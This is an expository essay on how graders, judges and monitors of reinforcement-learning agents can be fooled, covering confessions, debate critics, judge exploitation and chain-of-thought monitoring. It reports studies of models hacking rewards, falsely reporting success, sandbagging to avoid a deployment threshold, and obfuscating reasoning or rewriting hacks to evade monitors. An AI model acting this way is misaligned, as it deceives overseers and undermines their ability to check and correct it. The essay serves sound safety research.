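The studies so far did not train models on the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward, r, was the share in the solver's favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

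When the judge read the solution alone, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy eventually fell, because the solver learned to write text that misled the judge. In the other version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, reading the solution and writing a short critique for the judge. The critic earned 1 − r, where r was the solver's reward. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the judge nor the critic saw the solver's private reasoning.

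| How the model trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward computed from the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability is more useful than the gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

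The critic also needed limits, because in preliminary runs it won almost every time by writing long critiques. The researchers penalised critiques above a set length, testing limits of up to 150 words. In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism.

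Another test bears on whether a better-informed model can inform a grader. The critic learned to judge solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. Recognizing that a solution is wrong is a different skill from convincing a grader of it, and the judge may also be too resistant to changing its verdict, or too inconsistent, to train the critic well in persuasion.

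### A second output rewarded for honesty

Opponents and critics have to discover a problem that the agent may already know about. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how to get this information directly from the agent. After the agent answers, it receives a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) requesting a report on its answer. In this report, called a confession, the agent lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

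A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

Because confessions are rewarded separately, the agent also still has a reason to do the work. The pipeline agent earns more from the main grader by fixing the totals than by admitting in its final message that they are wrong. If it fails and falsely reports success, it can then earn the confession reward by disclosing the failed check.

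The agent also keeps its reward for the false message, so this training does not discourage it. OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis that reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. If a developer used a confession to lower the reward for the answer, the agent would again have an incentive to conceal bad behaviour.

A model that confesses has an advantage over any outside critic. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that answered and can draw on what that model computed while answering, including reasoning it never wrote down. A truthful confession could therefore bring the grader's knowledge closer to the agent's.

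The confession judge sees much less. It receives the user's prompt, the model's answer, the request for a confession and the confession, but not the chain of thought. In the online discussion of their post, Barak, Wu and colleagues said they left the reasoning out because including it hadn't seemed to help much, and because they wanted a method that would still work if models' reasoning became unreadable. For an agent, the judge would also need the relevant tool outputs, because it can't confirm an admission about a failed check from the final message alone.

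### Why a judge that is easy to fool might be enough

Like any other grader, the confession judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still the easier way to earn the confession reward. They describe a programming problem on which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking is the better way to earn the main reward.

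The odds differ for the confession. Let a be the probability that the judge believes a false denial, and v the probability that it can verify an honest admission. If either outcome earns 1 and anything else earns 0, honesty pays more whenever

v > a.

If the judge believes half of all false denials, a is 0.5. A model whose admissions pass 90% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.9 for confessing and 0.5 for denying. The earlier formula for when lying gets more reward than honesty used an h of 0.2, because an ordinary grader gives little for an admitted failure. Here h is 0.9, so with no penalty for a rejected claim, lying would get more reward only if the judge caught fewer than 10% of false denials, compared with 80% before.

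Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because an admission directs the judge to one fault, and confirming it takes less work than searching the whole answer for faults. A model that deliberately hacked a test can also show exactly how it did so.

The researchers tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge that graded both its answers and its confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. In one, the user wanted a letter from a famous chef that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing labels such as "(12)" after sentences of a different length. As training continued, the judge got worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. In its confession about the letter, the model reported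 that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the word counts.

The argument predicts this result, and the setting suits the argument well. The model could easily detect that it hadn't counted properly, and once it had reported this in a sentence, even a weak judge could check that sentence.

### Results on other tests

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, using relatively little data and computation, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct such as hacking, scheming and breaking instructions. Averaged over the evaluations, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%.

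This is a share of all test cases, not of violations. On a test where the model broke instructions in half of the cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed. If it broke them in only a tenth of cases, the same rate would mean 44%. OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. Confession training can't correct these misses, because the model has nothing to disclose.

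Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had therefore failed an objective. When it had behaved well, its confessions were already mostly accurate before training.

Confessions got worse on one evaluation, which tests for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer questions wrongly. In most of the missed cases after training, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't admit that it did so to avoid crossing the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. In the discussion, they agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why.

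Confessions were also given to monitors that normally read a model's chain of thought. In many of these tests, monitors did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which isn't a violation, so a confession doesn't have to list it. A model may also answer the questions in the confession request honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

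### When the confession reports no problem

The argument for confessions depends on admissions being easy to verify. One commenter on the post objected that a report of no problems is as hard to verify as the original work. A model that behaved like the human simulator in the vault example would leave out exactly the problems that a human would miss. It could also present a trivial fault as the worst thing it had done.

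In the commenter's example, a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering unaided, but if the model explains it, there is a 5% chance that the judge fails to understand and marks the confession as inaccurate. The model is then 50 times as likely to lose its reward by confessing as by keeping quiet, so training would favour keeping quiet.

Barak and colleagues replied that a model can't predict perfectly which false statements it will get away with, so admission is safer. They were also considering giving the judge more computing time than the model it checks, and heavily penalizing the model for failing to report any tampering or judgement call. In the commenter's example, the penalty for a discovered omission would have to be more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood admission. If the judge noticed 1% of such omissions, the required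 penalty would fall to five times that loss.

Another suggestion was to build tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat that the developers know about, much as OpenAI knowingly gave GPT-5 impossible tasks. The judge could then reward honest reports of cheating that it would otherwise have missed. This works only if a model that learns to be honest about planted opportunities is also honest about the ones nobody planted, and a capable model may learn to recognise which are planted.

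Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards with the same imbalance, though not confessions. Their models read a short Python function and judged whether it was correct. Calling it correct always earned b, because the grader had no way to check that verdict. Calling it buggy earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the function really failed. If a share p of the model's bug reports pass this check, then on a faulty function an honest report earns more on average when

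pr/b > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models started with p at 0.735 and 0.708, so a confirmed bug report had to earn about 1.4 times the reward of an unchecked verdict of "correct". They also tested logic problems and school mathematics. In every setting, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing most of the time. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model's reports became more accurate before bluffing replaced them. When rewards were random, regardless of whether the report was valid, every run with pr/b below 1 collapsed into bluffing.

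Raising the reward for reports too far made the code models worse at recognising correct functions. At pr/b = 2, they still recognised them about as often as before training. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, even though a false bug report could never pass the check. Learning to report bugs in faulty code had also affected their verdicts on correct code. A large bonus for serious admissions, or a large penalty for omissions, might similarly lead models to confess to things they hadn't done.

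Giving a model a place to disclose problems, without training it to do so, may add little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 records of an agent's work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each record, a tool had accepted a database query but never returned the results, and the record ended with a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer the question and then fill in a structured form with a section for listing unresolved issues or declaring that there were none.

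In two runs, the model disclosed the missing results on the form in 29% and 30% of cases and declared that nothing was unresolved in the other 71% and 70%. Rocchia also compared the forms with the answers in the second run and found that in all 70 cases where the answer left out the problem, the form did too. The model wasn't simply unaware of the problem, because when Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 records in that check. The study used one model and a form that Rocchia had designed. The model wrote the form together with its answer, whereas OpenAI requests a confession afterwards.

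## How richer inputs give the agent more to optimize against

The agent writes its own confession, final message, code comments and chain of thought. Opponents of information parity argue that giving the grader any of these offers the agent another way to earn reward without doing the work. For example, the agent has to correct a pipeline's totals or tamper with the check if the grader checks only whether those totals match the shop's live database. If the grader also reads a long explanation of the repair, the agent may find it easier to improve the explanation than to correct the totals.

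This argument faces a simple objection, which is that a grader can ignore whatever doesn't help it.

### An ideal grader loses nothing by seeing more

Suppose a developer has found the best grading rule for a view v and then adds another input, w. The grader can still use the old rule, in which case every episode earns the same reward as before and training has the same effect. The best rule for v and w together therefore can't be worse than the best rule for v alone.

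Economists have a stronger version of this result. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and has to base pay on the outcome. In one example, a repairman maintains a machine, and the owner sees only how long it runs before it breaks. Some breakdowns are caused by a part the repairman can't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when that part was the one he couldn't control.

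Let a be the worker's effort, x the outcome and y an extra signal. The signal adds nothing if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into

P(x, y | a) = m(x, y) · n(x, a),

because effort then appears only in the part that depends on the outcome. Holmstrom proved that a signal can make both parties better off exactly when the probability doesn't split in this way. This holds however noisy the signal is, provided it costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field, and extends it to cases that the original proof didn't cover.

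The owner in this model knows how likely each signal is at each level of effort, works out the best contract in advance and keeps to it. Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may be useless to an owner who can offer only simple contracts. The repairman chooses only how hard to work and can't write the signal. By contrast, a judge model reading an agent's trajectory has no figures for how often failed agents write a given sentence and can't reliably disregard a paragraph it has read, and the agent wrote much of that trajectory.

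### Why it can pay not to look

Even an employer who reasons perfectly can be worse off seeing more if they can't promise to ignore what they see. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives an example in which an expert chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the right choice depends on whether the state of the world is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. Half of all experts are able. An able expert always recognises state 1 but can only guess in state 0, while the other experts guess in both. Nobody, including the experts themselves, knows which experts are able, and the experts care only about how able the employer thinks they are.

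If the employer sees only whether the choice turned out right, experts do best to follow their own judgement, which is right five times in eight. Now suppose the employer also sees which action the expert chose. If experts follow their judgement, the employer would draw these conclusions:

| Expert's choice | Probability of being able if the choice was right | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
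| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0, whatever the state turns out to be. Experts therefore stop following their judgement and all make the same choice, which is right only half the time. The employer learns nothing about which experts are able.

The employer would have to commit in advance to not looking at the expert's actions, because once the expert has chosen, looking can only help the employer. Prat shows that the employer is most tempted to look in the same cases where the expert's expectation of being observed does harm. A developer can make this commitment more easily, by leaving the agent's actions out of the grader's input.

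The harm in this example comes from rewarding the appearance of ability. If a judge grades whether the pipeline agent worked like a skilled engineer, an agent with a clue that points to an unusual fault may score better by running the standard checks than by following the clue. A program that rewards only correct totals would not give the agent this reason to conform, even if it recorded every command.

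Prat finds that an employer benefits from seeing the consequences of an employee's choice, and that the better the employer can see them, the safer it is to see the choice as well. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that even seeing the consequences can hurt when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

An employer can also look at the evidence but give it less weight. According to *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the more a decision depends on data that people can manipulate, the more they manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. A decision-maker can therefore gain by committing to give such data less weight than it seems to deserve. For example, if a judge gives credit for every check in the transcript, agents will learn to run trivial checks, and the number of checks will become a weaker sign of the quality of the work. *BabelJudge*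 (2026) describes a similar weakness in judges that compare two trajectories, a preference for the longer one whether or not the extra steps add anything.

### Judges misled by extra material

Judge models can also go wrong when the extra material is accurate and nobody is trying to deceive them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what three judge models saw when they checked text for errors. Showing them the source material helped a great deal, and on one benchmark it raised balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, where guessing scores 0.5. The weakest judge with the source did better than the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

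Other additions made the judges worse. When the judges checked news summaries, seeing the article raised their precision (the share of their complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. A plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents was less harmful and lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points.

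Withholding relevant material from the judge also made results worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work in response to feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

More context doesn't always help judges evaluate agents either. Advani tested whether judges could tell false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65, even with a full specification of the correct result, which is more than the agent had. On tasks involving everyday apps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 without the task description, 0.289 with it and 0.274 with a checklist as well. The same checklist raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.537.

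### What the agent writes and what it can't change

Some of the grader's inputs are much easier than others for an agent to improve without doing better work. The agent can make a log on the company's server show matching totals only by correcting the table or tampering with the evidence, but it can make its report sound better just by changing the words. Training produces many wordings and reinforces those that the grader accepts.

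| Input | How an agent could improve it without doing better work |
|---|---|
| Final message, code comments, chain of thought | Write something more convincing |
| Tests the agent wrote | Write tests that always pass |
| Output of commands the agent chose | Run only the checks it expects to pass |
| Log on a server the agent can't alter | Satisfy the check that the log records without fixing the fault |

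Not all tool outputs count as environment records, because the agent can write some of them itself. It can run a command that only prints "all checks pass", and that line will appear in the transcript among genuine results.

A failed agent can make the same claim as a successful one, so an ideal grader would give an unsupported claim little weight, but judge models give it more. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges decided whether answers were correct, with and without an explanation. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. Deliberately persuasive explanations lowered it by 12.5 points, so an agent can mislead a judge without trying to.

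The explanations changed even confident verdicts. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases after a plausible explanation was added, and in 10% of cases after an empty explanation that offered no support for the answer.

The same problem arises when judges have a record of what happened. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that judges can trust an agent's account of its work over the evidence they can see.

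In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in which an agent identifies the customer, narrates a plan and gives a polished confirmation even though the booking returned an error. They used episodes with known outcomes to rewrite a judge's instructions. On new customer-service episodes, this judge passed 11.5% of failures, compared with 17.3% for a judge with general instructions. The improvement is weak evidence because it came from only three episodes.

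Agents can also address the judge directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that use hidden instructions or special formatting to trigger a judge's approval. An agent can place these only in inputs that it can write.

Agent-written inputs can still be useful despite these risks. An agent's admission can alert the grader to a fault it would otherwise have missed. The chain of thought may reveal an intention that no log records, although training against it can teach the agent to hide such intentions.

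### How much harm a fuller view can absorb

The two sides of the argument fit into one formula. Let b be the share of faulty episodes in which the fault lies outside the grader's view. The grader accepts a share f of these. It accepts a share e of the remaining faulty episodes, in which the fault is in view but the grader misses or excuses it. The false acceptance rate is then

b·f + (1 − b)·e.

Suppose a grader reads the pipeline agent's message and looks over its files, but 70% of faults aren't visible there. If the grader accepts 90% of the hidden faults and 10% of the visible ones, its false acceptance rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. With the same acceptance rates, a fuller view that hides only 5% of faults would lower this to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

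Opponents of parity would reply that e will rise above 0.1, because the added inputs make the grader easier to mislead. The table shows how far e can rise before the gain disappears.

| View | Hidden faults (b) | Acceptance of visible faults (e) | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and files | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Fuller view | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fuller view | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
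| Fuller view | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fuller view | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The fuller view loses its advantage only when e reaches about 0.65. If e is the same under both views, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of hidden faults under the narrower and fuller views, the fuller view lowers the false acceptance rate by

(b₁ − b₂)(f − e).

This is positive whenever e is below f, so the fuller view is better as long as the grader is less likely to accept a fault when the fault is visible.

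The opponents' case is stronger when the grader already sees most of what matters. Suppose the grader has the tool outputs, which leaves 15% of faults hidden, and adding the chain of thought would reduce this to 5%. The false acceptance rate before the change is 0.22. The gain would vanish if the reasoning raised e from 0.10 to about 0.18.

In Mohammadi's support-desk test, two thirds of the faults left the agent's reply unchanged, so b was about 0.67 for the judge that read only the request and the reply. That judge accepted 39% of all faulty runs, while the judge that checked every step accepted 14%. But when the fault was an invented promise, which was visible to both judges, the first judge accepted 50% of the runs and the second accepted 82%.

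This mostly reflects the reply-only judge's tendency to reject runs whether or not they were faulty, including 33% of the correct ones, although it looks like the rise in e that opponents predict. The formula doesn't count rejections of correct work, and a grader that rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

The formula also describes a single moment, but training changes its terms. With the narrow view in the pipeline example, about 95% of the faulty episodes that earn reward have hidden faults, so training mostly reinforces hidden faults. With the fuller view, about 68% of the faulty episodes that earn reward have faults that the grader saw and misjudged. Training then mostly reinforces whatever led the grader to misjudge them, so e is likely to rise.

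### Training makes wrong answers more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that training raised the share of wrong answers a judge accepted to well above 65%. A model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made answers like those it had accepted more likely and answers like those it had rejected less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Zhou also stopped the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to assess.

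Over two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted became shorter on average, and they were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors.

Other judges made the same mistakes. A 14-billion-parameter model accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from after it. Even when three models from different companies had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers from after training. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate didn't diverge from accuracy, so the judge's reward caused the divergence.

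The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason normally, it solved about 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where the agent usually fails. It also varies by chance from run to run, and in a repeat of the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Google model, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

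These results show that e can rise past the break-even point in the pipeline example, but not that a fuller view causes the rise, because the judge's view never changed. The judge saw the problem and the model's answer but no reference answer, so it had nothing like a log or a verified total to check the model's writing against. The experiment shows a risk in graders that have to rely on agent-written text, but it provides little evidence about adding environment records.

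### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou first told the same judge to recompute the answer and reject the model's if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though it had access to the model's answer throughout.

A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted far more when instructed to recompute, which shows that the model's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

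Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and then checked whether the two answers matched. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

In the pipeline example, a judge with the fuller view would accept 73% of faulty episodes if e were 0.719, which is worse than 66% with the narrow view. If e were 0.012, it would accept about 6%. The judge has the same material in both cases. The remedy changes the order in which the judge uses the agent's writing, and the developer doesn't have to withhold any of it.

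Committing to its own solution first helps a judge only if it can solve the task. In a test on programming problems, a judge picked the most convincing of 16 attempts, and Zhou compared the judge's pass rate with the share of chosen programs that worked. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

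The judge's mistakes also have to differ from the agent's. A judge with access to the shop's database could calculate Friday's total before reading the agent's report, but if it made the same time-zone error as the agent, it would accept the faulty table. Many agent tasks, such as rewriting a program, also have no single answer that a judge could write down and match exactly.

### How fast and how far judges give way

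In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on similar problems against several judges. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. One accepted solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

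The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters. "Halfway" means the midpoint between the judge's starting rate of accepting wrong answers and 100%.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Accepted in steps 101 to 150 | Steps to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.9% | 99% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% | 26 |
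| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 26.8% | 89% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 76% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.1% | 47% | 192 |

The last figure is an estimate because three of the four runs ended before reaching the halfway point. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were exploited less (correlation −0.69). But judges of similar size from different companies differed widely, and 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from the effect of its lead over the model being trained.

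If the pattern also holds for judges that become more accurate because they see more, a fuller view would make a judge harder to fool. Wang's experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the judge but not what the judge saw.

### Which flaws training finds

A judge may have many flaws that training never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare an answer with a reference. These judges have the information that the judges in the previous two studies lacked, but some still accept worthless answers. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, and "Thought process:" on 61%.

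Training can reinforce such an answer only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of these two rates the flaw's exposure. If the pipeline agent ends 4% of its reports with a list of files it checked, and the judge accepts 30% of the failed repairs that come with such a list, the exposure is 1.2%. If the judge accepts 95% of the failed repairs that come with a different phrase, but the agent uses that phrase in only one report in a thousand, the exposure is about 0.1%. In a training step with 256 episodes, the list would lead to about three undeserved rewards and the phrase would usually lead to none.

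The researchers tested this idea on 14 kinds of worthless answer. The model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses on its own, so the researchers first trained it to give each kind at a low rate. Of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges, 12 led to exploitation. The flaw exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

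All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. If only one attempt in eight earns a reward of 1, that attempt scores 0.875 above the average, but if six do, each scores only 0.25 above it. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge is often the only one to earn a reward, so it has a large effect on the model. Long agent tasks with few honest successes would create the same conditions.

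A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the agent could exploit it. On hard problems, the agent exploited one judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model that judge was built from, at 0.933, in one. The agent never exploited another judge, which accepted each of the 14 worthless answers on at most 0.4% of problems.

Each additional piece of agent-written text that a grader sees adds phrases and formats that the grader might wrongly accept. Blocking them one at a time may not be enough. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, and in all four, the agent learned to exploit another.

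## Grading the agent's reasoning and internal states

It is harder to decide whether the grader should see an agent's chain of thought than anything else the agent writes. Using the chain of thought to set the reward can lead to obfuscation, where the reasoning comes to look harmless while the bad behaviour continues. Grading internal states carries a similar risk.

Developers can use an agent's reasoning to detect problems without using it to set the reward. They might read it to decide whether to block an action, repair a faulty task or delay a release. Because the reward then doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in its reasoning, training doesn't directly favor reasoning that looks better. If the reward depends on a grader's verdict on the reasoning, training makes the agent more likely to write reasoning the grader approves of.

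### What the reasoning adds to a monitor's view

Much of the debate goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described experiments at OpenAI in March 2025. They monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models while it trained on programming tasks. The model had learned two hacks that worked in nearly every task, earning the reward without correct code. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, which gave them known cases to check their monitoring against.

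One experiment compared two monitors based on GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. One monitor saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also saw its reasoning.

| What the monitor saw | First hack caught | Second hack caught | Average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of flagged episodes that contained one of the two hacks. It understates how often the monitors were right, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the text search detected only these two hacks. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been other hacks.

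At these rates, the monitor would miss 400 of every 1,000 hacked episodes without the reasoning and 50 with it. This is strong evidence for parity of observation in a monitor, at least for an agent that has had no reason to hide its intentions. The researchers also used the monitor to find and repair faulty tasks during training, and it flagged the second hack before they noticed it.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

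Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks and included the monitor's verdict in the reward. In this experiment, the monitor read only the chain of thought. The agent could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. An episode counted as cheating if the agent's code passed the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests.

When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent learned to cheat and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost every instance of cheating. The researchers trained another agent that earned the reward only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor.

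A small example shows why this can help and then backfire. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task eight times. One attempt repairs the code, six cheat and reveal it in the reasoning, and one cheats without revealing it. If only the tests count, all eight attempts earn 1, so none is above average and training favours none of them. If the reward also penalises cheating found by a perfectly reliable reader of the reasoning, the six revealed cheats earn 0 and the average falls to 0.25. The repair and the unrevealed cheat are then both 0.75 above average, so training favours them equally.

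Throughout training, the agent with the monitor in its reward solved more tasks honestly than the other agent and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

The researchers also tested whether it would be better to use the monitor to filter finished work instead of using it in training. They let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions with this filter than the agent trained without it, and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the other agent's stayed low.

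A developer could in principle stop training before that point, but finding it requires a separate measure of cheating. The researchers had built one into these tasks, but most real tasks lack one. Without it, a developer who sees the monitor flag fewer cases can't tell whether the agent has stopped cheating or the monitor has stopped detecting it.

The monitor in this experiment couldn't see the agent's actions, and Baker and colleagues note that cheating this simple succeeded only for that reason. Their result is about a grader that relies entirely on text the agent wrote, so it doesn't show what would happen under full parity. They expect more capable models to manage more complex hacks without legible reasoning, but they didn't test this.

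Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of whether reward hacks can be hidden from a monitor that reads transcripts. Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and had the model rewrite them to be less noticeable. One rewrite lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. After up to 50 rewrites, between which the model could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

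Anthropic considers the longer test unrealistically hostile because the company doesn't train against this monitor. Such training would give the agent far more than 50 attempts, although the agent would see only its reward and not the monitor's reasoning. Even before any rewriting, and with access to the transcript, the monitor also failed to reliably detect one hack, a form of misreporting in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it.

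### The policy against grading reasoning

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", which means using a somewhat less capable or more expensive model in order to leave the reasoning out of the reward and keep it useful to monitors. If an agent learned to hide its intentions completely, developers would have to rely on its actions, outputs and internal states, much as they did before reasoning models.

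OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models, according to a post by Korbak, Carroll and Baker on how well models can control their own reasoning. Anthropic reports that it doesn't train against monitors that read reasoning or internal activations, with two exceptions. It filtered some training examples from earlier models with a tool that could read their reasoning, and a technical error exposed reasoning to some graders.

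Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader is a deliberate break in parity of observation. It does less harm when the same evidence appears elsewhere. If the pipeline agent writes in its reasoning that a check failed and then reports that all checks passed, a grader with the log can still reject the report, because the log shows the failure. But suppose the check passes, and the agent writes in its reasoning that the daily totals look wrong because of time zones. If it then reports that the totals are correct, a grader that can't see the reasoning will probably reward the false report.

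A person who reads that episode later can add a check for time zones, so future rewards will account for this kind of error. This keeps the episode's reasoning out of its own reward, but if developers fix only the problems that the reasoning reveals, training can still reinforce the ones it doesn't. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

Anthropic tries to limit the effect by separating the data it uses to find a problem, develop a remedy and train the model. When a monitor or an audit finds a problem, researchers recreate it in a simple evaluation and use that evaluation to test possible remedies. They build the training data from a third set of situations and keep the original monitors and audits as a final test.

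Developers have other reasons to shape reasoning, such as making it shorter or fit to show to users. For the second purpose, Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the original reasoning alone and showing users a summary written by another model.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an error had let reward code access the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

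Anthropic was uncertain how much this had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought the error might have made the model better at reasoning without showing it or at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task without being detected, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%.

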